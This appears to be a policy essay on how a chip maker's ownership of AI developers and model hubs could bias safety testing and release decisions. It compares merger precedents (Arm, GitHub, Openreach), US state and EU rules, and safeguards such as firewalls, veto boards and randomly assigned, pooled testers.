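The FTC feared that Nvidia would use its control of Arm against competitors in three markets: driver-assistance systems, networking products for data centres, and processors for cloud computing. It also worried that Nvidia would learn about products that Arm's licensees were still developing. Licensees share this information with Arm because they need its help with design and testing and because Arm does not compete with them. Finally, the FTC expected Arm to drop useful innovations if Nvidia thought they would hurt Nvidia's business. British and European regulators had similar concerns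 and added more markets, including chips for games, according to the law firm WSGR.

Nvidia replied that it had every reason to license Arm's designs widely. NVIDIA, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021) says that better and cheaper processors would "expand demand for NVIDIA's complementary GPUs", the chips Nvidia sells for graphics and AI. Jensen Huang now makes the same argument about free AI models. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover processors that compete directly with Nvidia's own, and those were the FTC's concern.

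The companies also made eight promises. A separate company would handle all licensing outside China, with firewalls to stop it from passing customers' secrets to Nvidia. Customers would get new designs at substantially the same time as Nvidia's engineers, on non-discriminatory terms and with as much technical support as before. Arm-based products would work with other companies' products as well as with Nvidia's. The remaining promises covered customers' place on Arm's technical advisory board and the publication of changes to Arm's instruction set, the basic commands a processor can carry out.

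No court decided whether these promises were enough, because Nvidia and SoftBank called off the deal in February 2022, citing "significant regulatory challenges" (NVIDIA and SoftBank, 2022). SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance, and Nvidia kept a 20-year licence to Arm's technology. The FTC said this was the first time in many years that companies had abandoned a merger of this type during litigation.

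Nvidia has so far promised much less for Hugging Face than it did for Arm. It has not publicly promised a separate company, a firewall around the records of who uses which models, or new features for competitors at the same time as Nvidia gets them. But Nvidia wrote the Arm promises under pressure from several regulators, and it may offer more if one of those regulators objects to this deal.

After the deal collapsed, Arm gave up its neutrality and began competing with some of its customers when it introduced its own data-centre processor in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US FTC reportedly launches antitrust probe into Arm* reports that the FTC is now looking into whether Arm denies customers licences or gives them inferior designs. The regulator had told Arm earlier in the year to preserve documents, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Free Malaysia Today's *Arm Holdings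 to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (2026).

Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, also took Arm to court, accusing it of withholding chip-testing tools that their contract required it to supply (Reuters, in Dunya News, *Qualcomm, Arm head to court again in high-stakes contract dispute*, 2026). In October a jury found that Arm had breached a licensing agreement and interfered in Qualcomm's dealings with Meta. It awarded Qualcomm $2 (Law360, *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*). The small award may mean that Qualcomm lost little, and Arm had called the alleged losses speculative. But a contract gives a company little protection if enforcing it takes years and yields $2. The dispute also suggests that blocking one buyer keeps a supplier neutral only until the supplier sees more profit in competing with its customers.

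### Microsoft and GitHub

GitHub is the closest match to Hugging Face. Programmers use it to store, share and work on software, much of it open source. AI developers use Hugging Face in the same way for models. Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018. Competitors worried that Microsoft would make GitHub work better with its own programming tools and its Azure cloud service than with theirs.

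Microsoft promised that GitHub would operate independently and remain open to all developers, who could keep using whichever tools, operating systems and clouds they liked. No regulator made this promise binding. The European Commission approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub in October 2018 without conditions. It reasoned that Microsoft would not want to make GitHub less open, because developers were able and willing to move to other sites and GitHub would lose its value if they left.

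The promise of openness has held up fairly well. Developers still use GitHub to build software for Amazon's and Google's clouds. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, at first relied on models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, but in 2024 GitHub began offering models from Anthropic and Google as well. Copilot also showed that an owner can benefit in ways nobody thought to discuss when the purchase was made. OpenAI had trained the original model on public code from GitHub, and in 2022 a group of programmers sued, saying that Copilot violated the terms of their licences. Anyone could have copied that code, so Microsoft didn't need to own GitHub for this to happen, but the promise about tools and clouds did not cover training AI.

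GitHub's promised independence lasted a little under seven years. In August 2025 its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, said he would step down, and Microsoft did not plan to replace him. GitHub's leaders would instead answer to Microsoft's CoreAI group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025). GitHub already belonged to CoreAI, though some reports described the change as a move into that group. The difference was that GitHub would no longer have its own chief executive. CRN's *Microsoft Moves GitHub Into CoreAI Group, CEO Confirms Upcoming Departure* quotes Dohmke as saying that GitHub had "never been stronger", with more than 150 million developers.

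GitHub no longer has its own chief executive, so nobody has the sole job of running it and objecting when its interests differ from Microsoft's. This doesn't mean that GitHub treats competitors worse. A check one year after Microsoft completed the purchase, like the one proposed for Hugging Face, would have found GitHub's separate management still in place.

GitHub has also had to decide whether to remove dangerous code when its owner, Microsoft, had an interest in the outcome. In March 2021, while criminals were breaking into thousands of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, a security researcher published code on GitHub that showed how to exploit the flaws. GitHub removed it. Several security experts complained to Motherboard, the technology site of *Vice*, that GitHub hosted similar code aimed at other companies' products. GitHub said its rules prohibited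 code for exploiting a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively using.

GitHub may well have been right, since many organisations had not yet installed Microsoft's repair. But the decision protected both the public and Microsoft's reputation, and outsiders could not tell how much each had influenced it. Three months later GitHub published clearer rules that allowed most security research, explained when it would remove code during an attack, and let people appeal. Nvidia could publish rules like these for Hugging Face before a similar dispute arises over a Nemotron model.

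Microsoft was not the largest cloud company in 2018, and a developer who disliked its plans for GitHub could avoid Microsoft altogether. However, a developer who leaves Hugging Face will probably still need Nvidia's chips.

### BT and Openreach

Openreach, which BT owns, runs Britain's main telephone and broadband network. BT sells broadband over the network, as do competitors such as Sky, which pay Openreach for access. In a 2016 review, the regulator Ofcom found that Openreach had an "incentive to make decisions in the interests of BT", according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Shows How it Will Monitor Openreach Independence from BT* (2017). In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it owed other companies for installing high-speed lines late.

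In 2017, Ofcom accepted commitments from BT to turn Openreach into a distinct company with its own staff, management and strategy, rather than trying to make BT sell the network. Openreach got a board with a majority of independent directors and a legal purpose of serving all its customers equally. BT still owned Openreach and set its overall budget. Ofcom created a team, described in Ofcom's *The Openreach Monitoring Unit*, to check that Openreach did not favour BT's brands.

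The separation took a long time to settle. By June 2018 Ofcom considered progress "broadly satisfactory", but some steps were still incomplete (WiredGov's *Ofcom reports on more independent Openreach*). A year later, Ofcom reported real progress but said that BT and Openreach needed to strengthen Openreach's ability to set its own strategy (*Delivering a more independent Openreach*). Ofcom's next report, *Openreach Monitoring Unit Annual Monitoring Report*, said that some competitors were still worried about undue influence from BT.

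Ofcom's later reports are more favourable. *Monitoring Openreach's independence* (2024) says that Ofcom had met BT's competitors and had not found enough evidence to open new investigations. In 2025 Ofcom concluded that the commitments were working well and that compliance was well established in both companies, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2025). ISPreview reports that BT and Openreach had themselves reported some breaches over the previous year, and that Ofcom opened no formal investigation into them.

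Competitors are less satisfied. *Ofcom protesteth too much on Openreach independence* (Lennighan, 2024) pointed out that Ofcom declared the system a success and then listed a series of complaints from other network companies. Neither side is neutral, since Ofcom designed the arrangement and would like it to work, while the competitors would benefit from tighter rules on Openreach. The self-reported breaches are more informative than either side's opinion, because they suggest that staff know the rules and expect Ofcom to find out if they break them.

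Full-fibre broadband reached 6 per cent of the UK in 2018 and more than 60 per cent by 2024. Ofcom mentions this growth alongside the separation, but other companies were also building fibre networks over the same period and Ofcom had changed its rules to encourage investment, so it is impossible to say how much of the growth came from making Openreach independent. The separation did not end BT's dominance either. ISPreview's *Ofcom Set Out 2026 Market Review Changes to Boost UK Gigabit Broadband* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ofcom still found that BT had significant market power in several markets.

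Openreach is nevertheless the best evidence that an owner can keep a business and give up much of the day-to-day influence over it. DeepMind's founders wanted a similar arrangement from Google but didn't get it. The main difference is that BT had a regulator with legal powers, a permanent monitoring team and regular public reports, whereas DeepMind had an agreement that nobody outside Google could enforce. A chip maker could set up a separate company for Hugging Face, or for the staff who test its models, but without an outside monitor it would be hard to know whether the separation was real.

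### Harm to people who are not customers

The companies at risk in these disputes knew it and could act. Fifty-six witnesses of fact and ten experts gave evidence in the Illumina case, Qualcomm sued Arm, and Openreach's customers complain to Ofcom. But if a criminal uses an open-weight model to attack a hospital, the patients have no contract with the model's developer, can't protect themselves by switching to another supplier, and will probably never learn which model the criminal used.

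Customers' ability to leave may even make a model less safe. The European Commission was right that the threat of losing software developers would encourage Microsoft to keep GitHub open. The threat of losing users also encourages a model developer to remove safeguards that annoy them, because those safeguards mostly protect other people.

Ofcom can compare how quickly Openreach repairs lines for BT and for Sky. It is much harder to check whether a chip maker was too lenient about a model's dangers, because there is no second decision to compare it with. An outside group could judge the same test results independently, but it would need to see them before the release. A contract like the Open Offer wouldn't help, because giving everybody equal access to a dangerous model would spread the danger.

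In the Arm case, the FTC's concern most relevant to safety was that Arm would quietly drop innovations that Nvidia didn't like. This is harder to detect than a refusal to sell, because hardly anyone outside a company notices a project it never started. A chip maker might neglect a safeguard in the same way, such as one that made agents use less computing by stopping more often to ask for permission.

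A competition regulator could also have good reasons to approve a purchase that leaves the safety conflict in place. Foreclosure is profitable only if the owner takes business from competitors, but a chip maker can profit from releasing a model early even if no competitor loses business, because the new users need chips.

Grail's test, Galleri, could do serious harm if it missed a cancer or reported one that wasn't there. Clement mentions in a footnote that the US drug regulator does not review safety or effectiveness data for tests sold the way Galleri was, and that laboratories certify their own quality. Illumina expected most of its future profit to come from testing, so it had a reason to judge Galleri's performance generously. The court did not need to consider whether Illumina would judge its own test carefully, because it had to decide only whether the purchase would harm competition.

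## Which laws and safeguards could deal with the conflict?

No American law treats a chip maker's profit from releasing a model as a safety problem. Competition officials can block or reshape a purchase, but only to protect competition. California and New York make some developers report how they test their models, but neither state requires an outside tester, and both set a computing threshold that Nvidia's published models probably don't reach. European rules are stricter about both outside testing and the threshold. The safeguard with the best evidence comes from pollution control in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the inspectors.

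### The investigation of the Groq licence

The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia designed its deal with the chip company Groq to avoid a merger review. Citing the *New York Times*, Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says the department opened the inquiry soon after Nvidia announced the deal in December 2025 and has since sent the company a formal request for information. Reuters puts the price at $17 billion and Fortune at roughly $20 billion. According to PYMNTS, investigators had not reached a conclusion by September 2026. They could fine Nvidia but are unlikely to try to undo the deal.

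An Nvidia spokesperson called its Groq deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026) observes in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that this defends the result but does not explain why Nvidia chose that structure.

The structure matters because US law requires companies to notify the government and wait before completing a purchase of shares or assets worth more than roughly $130 million. An exclusive licence usually counts as an asset, because the seller gives up the right to use the technology or license it to anyone else. The seller keeps those rights under a non-exclusive licence, and hiring people is not a purchase, so Nvidia could pay billions to license Groq's technology and hire its founder without reporting a merger. A passive investor may also buy up to 10 per cent of a company's voting shares without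 giving notice.

Officials can still challenge an acquisition that harms competition, even if the companies didn't have to report it. Under the notification rules, they must also ignore any arrangement made to avoid reporting and judge the deal by its substance. But Stanciuc expects a case against Nvidia to be difficult, because officials would have to argue that the deal worked as a merger even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. The maximum fine for failing to notify is also small, at a little over $50,000 a day, or about $19 million a year, which is roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid.

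Nvidia's deal with Poolside has the same form, and the *Financial Times* reported that hiring Reflection AI's staff and licensing its technology could also avoid a lengthy review, according to Constantin. A merger review is one of the few times officials can require a buyer to make commitments before it takes over. If Nvidia licenses a developer's technology and hires its engineers, it may never have to explain what will happen to that developer's safety testing.

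A regulator can treat a deal as a merger even when one company doesn't buy the other. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had in effect carried out a merger when it hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and licensed its models. It then cleared the deal because it saw no serious harm to competition. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but it dropped the matter after the EU's top court limited its powers in the Illumina case.

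### The questions about Hugging Face

Nvidia is buying Hugging Face outright, so it can't avoid a review. The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) adds that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, but not the specific questions. When these reports came out in late October, the department had not yet opened an in-depth review.

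Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters, but in September it promised to keep the site open to other companies' models, chips and clouds. It also said then that its engineers could help improve the site's "safety" and "model evaluation". They may well do so, since Nvidia has far more money and computing power than Hugging Face, but this would also increase Nvidia's influence over testing.

The department is also looking at Nvidia's sales practices. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the Reuters story, officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The answer would help in judging the safety conflict, because if Nvidia has used scarce chips to sell other products, it could also use them to put pressure on a developer or an evaluator. 鲍 cautions that an investigation isn't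 evidence of wrongdoing and may never lead to a lawsuit.

### How far merger law can protect safety

Safety matters in an American merger review only if developers compete on it. Suppose businesses chose between Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection's Beam partly by how well each model resists instructions hidden in a web page. If Nvidia bought Reflection, it would have less reason to keep improving Nemotron's resistance, and the department could count that as harm. But the department couldn't make the same argument about a model that helps criminals attack people who aren't customers, because competition does little to protect those people.

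Conditions on a purchase could still help. The department could approve the Hugging Face deal only if Nvidia barred its chip and model teams from seeing the site's usage records, or let an outside panel decide complaints about Nemotron models. British ministers can intervene in a merger on a few grounds other than competition, which include national security but not AI safety. They intervened on national security grounds when Nvidia tried to buy Arm.

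A regulator can enforce merger conditions years after approving a purchase. China approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox on terms that included fair treatment of Chinese customers. In September 2025, its competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those terms. Nvidia said in its August 2026 quarterly filing that the finding concerned the weaker chips it sold in China to comply with US export controls, and that it could face fines or restrictions on its networking business. Merger conditions can be a real constraint, but a government may also use them in a dispute that has little to do with the original purchase.

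### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes any later training, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were.

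A developer could report that no outsider took part and still comply. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to hire auditors from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, and that the final law also lacks the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

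California requires developers to publish the summary before or when they release the model, which should prevent delays like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a developer can publish an open-weight model's summary and weights at the same moment, leaving outsiders no time to object before the release. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A conflict of interest is most likely to influence close calls, where a generous judgment will usually fit this exception.

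New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York law also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its latest rate of sales, Nvidia takes in $1 million in a little over a minute, so bad publicity would probably worry the company more than the fine.

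Both states' laws address ownership, though neither treats it as a conflict of interest. In deciding whether a developer is large, California includes the revenue of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. If Nvidia bought a small developer whose model was over the computing threshold, Nvidia's revenue would make that developer a large one with fuller duties. A licence-and-hire deal or a minority stake wouldn't have this effect unless it gave Nvidia control. Deals that can avoid a merger review can therefore also leave the original developer with lighter safety duties.

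New York requires a large private developer to tell the state who owns, or has owned in the past five years, 5 per cent or more of it. The developer must update the form when its ownership changes. State officials could use the form to find a chip maker's stake, but it covers only ownership, so it would not show Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio. Under the version of the contract attached to Nvidia's quarterly filing, Nvidia's total liability is capped at $105 billion, more than eight times the price of Hugging Face. The tenant's name is blacked out in that version.

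### The European code and the June 2026 order

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", whether or not its weights are open. Developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by signing the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code calls for qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

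Under the code, companies should also give the staff who assess risk enough independence and set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. These provisions come closer to dealing with the conflict than anything in the American laws, although they don't mention chip makers or owners. A bonus tied to chip sales would be hard to reconcile with them. Nvidia was not on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but it can propose its own way of showing compliance.

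In June 2026 President Trump issued an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The withdrawal would not have worked if Anthropic had published the models' weights.

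The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers any of Nvidia's models or whether officials consider who owns a developer.

| Rule | Models covered | Outside testing | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer reports how far it used outsiders | Affiliates' revenue counts |
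| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Same duty | Large private developers name owners of 5% or more |
| EU code | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Expected, with exceptions | Not covered, but risk staff need independence |
| June 2026 US order | Top models; details not public | Voluntary access for the government | Not public |

### Do the thresholds cover Nvidia's models?

Nvidia easily passes the revenue test, since it takes in $500 million in less than ten hours. The computing test is harder. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter the model uses on each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 330 billion operations. Reaching the American threshold would have taken about 300 trillion training tokens, and reaching the European one about 30 trillion. Developers typically use tens of trillions, so Ultra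 is probably far below the American threshold and fairly close to the European one.

If Ultra used all 550 billion of its parameters for every token, 30 trillion tokens would bring it to the American threshold too. It uses only some of them for each token, which saves chip time and keeps it outside the state laws, but computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. California's legislators seem to have expected this problem. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than those at the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and they told the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

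Nvidia's next large model may well be covered. Poolside's founders wanted at least 10,000 GB300 chips for a frontier model. If each chip performs a quadrillion useful operations a second, a training run on 10,000 of them would pass the American threshold in about four months. Nvidia has the chips and has offered jobs to the engineers.

### Disclosure

The simplest safeguard is to disclose the conflict in the same document as the test results. Nvidia has already described its general interest to investors, saying in its August securities filing that demand for open models "promotes use of our products worldwide" and warning that restrictions on other companies' models could hurt its business. Few people who download a Nemotron model will read that filing, so the same statement belongs in the model card. Evaluators should also disclose grants of computing power, supply contracts and guarantees.

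Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased if nothing else changes. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more if the guess was too high exaggerated more when they had to disclose how they were paid, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing allowed for some of the exaggeration, but not enough. The experiment was small and the stakes were low, and a company may be more restrained than those advisers because it has a reputation to protect. Still, a reader who learns that Nvidia profits from open models can't work out how much to adjust a safety score.

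### A firewall inside the company

A firewall would keep people who sell chips from influencing people who test models. The head of testing would report to someone with no sales targets, and sales staff would not see test results before the release decision. Pay for the people who test models and approve releases would not depend on chip sales, downloads or launch dates.

In 2003, ten Wall Street investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion after investigators accused them of letting their analysts praise companies' shares to win those companies' banking business. The banks had to separate the analysts from the bankers and stop paying analysts out of banking revenue. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts whose banks did business with a company were afterwards no more likely than others to recommend its shares, but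 were still more reluctant to issue a negative recommendation. This is worrying for safety testing because testers need to report bad results when they find them.

Share awards are hard to separate from the chip business. In May 2026 Nvidia issued shares worth about $209 million to key employees of a company it had just bought, according to its August filing. Paying safety staff in cash would avoid this problem, though a single model release would rarely move Nvidia's share price by much. Bonuses for meeting a launch date are probably the greater danger. A firewall would also need an outside monitor, as the separation of Openreach from BT did.

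### A safety board with a veto

A board with a veto could stop a release that the company's executives wanted. OpenAI has a similar arrangement: when it reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a committee of its non-profit parent could halt the release of a model. Directors must also set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security. Because state officials are involved, OpenAI can't quietly drop the arrangement, as Google could with DeepMind's ethics board.

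Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a board works. If it never blocks a release, it may be weak, or it may never have seen a dangerous model. It also depends on managers for information. At a chip maker, such a board would need members whom the chief executive can't remove, access to the original test results, and its own adviser to interpret them. Nvidia's rules don't specify whether an executive can overrule its level 5 committee.

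The board would also need practical control of the model, which Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board lacked. For an open-weight release, the company could require a digital key held by the board before anyone can upload the model weights.

### Government testing

Government testers don't depend on the developer for income, and unlike private evaluators, they may have access to classified knowledge about weapons. The British and American institutes have found faults that developers then fixed. If testing is voluntary, though, a developer can refuse to take part, or can release the model despite poor results. A law could require developers to give government testers access before release and let officials delay a model that fails.

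Governments also have their own interests. The Trump administration hopes Reflection AI will compete with cheap Chinese open models, Constantin reports, so officials may be disappointed if tests delay one of Reflection's models. When Reuters asked about Hugging Face, the Justice Department said it would continue to prioritise "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. The Commerce Department both licenses Nvidia's exports and runs the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. The government collects a 25 per cent tariff on the H200 chips Nvidia sells to China under licence. The sums are small, because these sales make up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and nothing suggests they have affected a test.

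Political interests are probably stronger than financial ones and can change with an election. This is a reason to give testers legal protection from ministers and to publish the testers' findings, as many countries do with accident investigators.

### Testers paid from a common pool

The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own testers. The best evidence for this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where many factories must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Factories traditionally chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

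*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of another system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. One group kept choosing and paying its auditors. The other got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated the measurements at a sample of these factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their original readings had been accurate.

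Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors chose numbers that would let the factories pass. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that exceeded a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to the new system having more honest auditors.

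Factories under the new system also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. This is rare evidence that changing who pays the tester can reduce the danger itself as well as improve the reports.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. The regulator could also punish or close a factory, and no American official has comparable authority over the release of a model. Above all, smokestack emissions have a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument. AI evaluators disagree about which tests to run and what score is too dangerous, so an assigned tester would still have a lot of discretion.

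A similar system for AI could charge developers a levy, which a public body would use to pay qualified testers and buy them computing power. The body would assign testers at random and have a second team repeat some of their work. Evaluators would then no longer need to please Nvidia, or developers that depend on Nvidia for chips. New York already requires large developers to fund its new AI office in proportionate shares, according to MultiState, but the office does not have to spend any of that money on outside testers.

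The shortage of testers would be a problem at first. If only three teams can assess biological risks, a developer will soon know all of them, and some of their staff may hope to work for it. A cooling-off period before testers can join a company they have assessed would help. Long-term, predictable funding would encourage new teams to form.

### One release under each safeguard

Suppose a chip maker owns a developer that has finished a new model, and the chip maker plans to publish the weights on the day it launches a new chip. If the company bears 30 per cent of the harm and the other figures are those of the earlier invented example, a manager who counts chip profits will release the model unless the probability of disaster is above 3.7 per cent. That threshold falls to 1.3 per cent if the manager ignores chip profits.

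The true probability is 2 per cent, but the developer's own testers, who know the launch date and choose the tests most likely to go well, estimate it at 1 per cent. If there is a safety board, it applies a limit of 1.5 per cent that the company published in advance.

| Safeguard | Step it changes | Estimated risk | Stops above | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% | 3.7% | Release |
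| Disclosure | Publishing the results | 1% | 3.7% | Release |
| Firewall around the managers | Deciding on release | 1% | 1.3% | Release |
| Board with a veto | Approving the upload | 1% | 1.5% | Release |
| Government testing, no power to block | Estimating the risk | 2% | 3.7% | Release |
| Pooled testers | Choosing and running the tests | 2% | 3.7% | Release |
| Pooled testers and firewall | Testing and deciding | 2% | 1.3% | Wait |
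| Pooled testers and board | Testing and approving | 2% | 1.5% | Wait |

No single safeguard would stop this release, because the conflict has affected both the risk estimate and the decision. With better testers, the managers would get an accurate estimate but still accept the risk because of the chip profits. A board with a sensible risk limit would still approve the model if it relied on the current estimate, which is too low.

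These results depend on the assumed figures. If the in-house testers had correctly estimated 2 per cent, either the firewall or the board would have been enough. If the true risk had been 4 per cent, pooled testers alone would have stopped the release. A firewall that protected the in-house testers as well as the managers might also have worked, and it would cost less than setting up a pool. Waiting can also be a mistake if the model is useful enough, so whoever sets the board's limit has to consider the public benefits.

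Even the best combination of laws and safeguards could fail because of the chip's launch date. Pooled testers need the model weeks before anyone uploads it, and the June order's 30 days is a reasonable guide. The developer would have to finish the model a month before the chip launch, or the chip maker would have to be willing to launch the chip without it.
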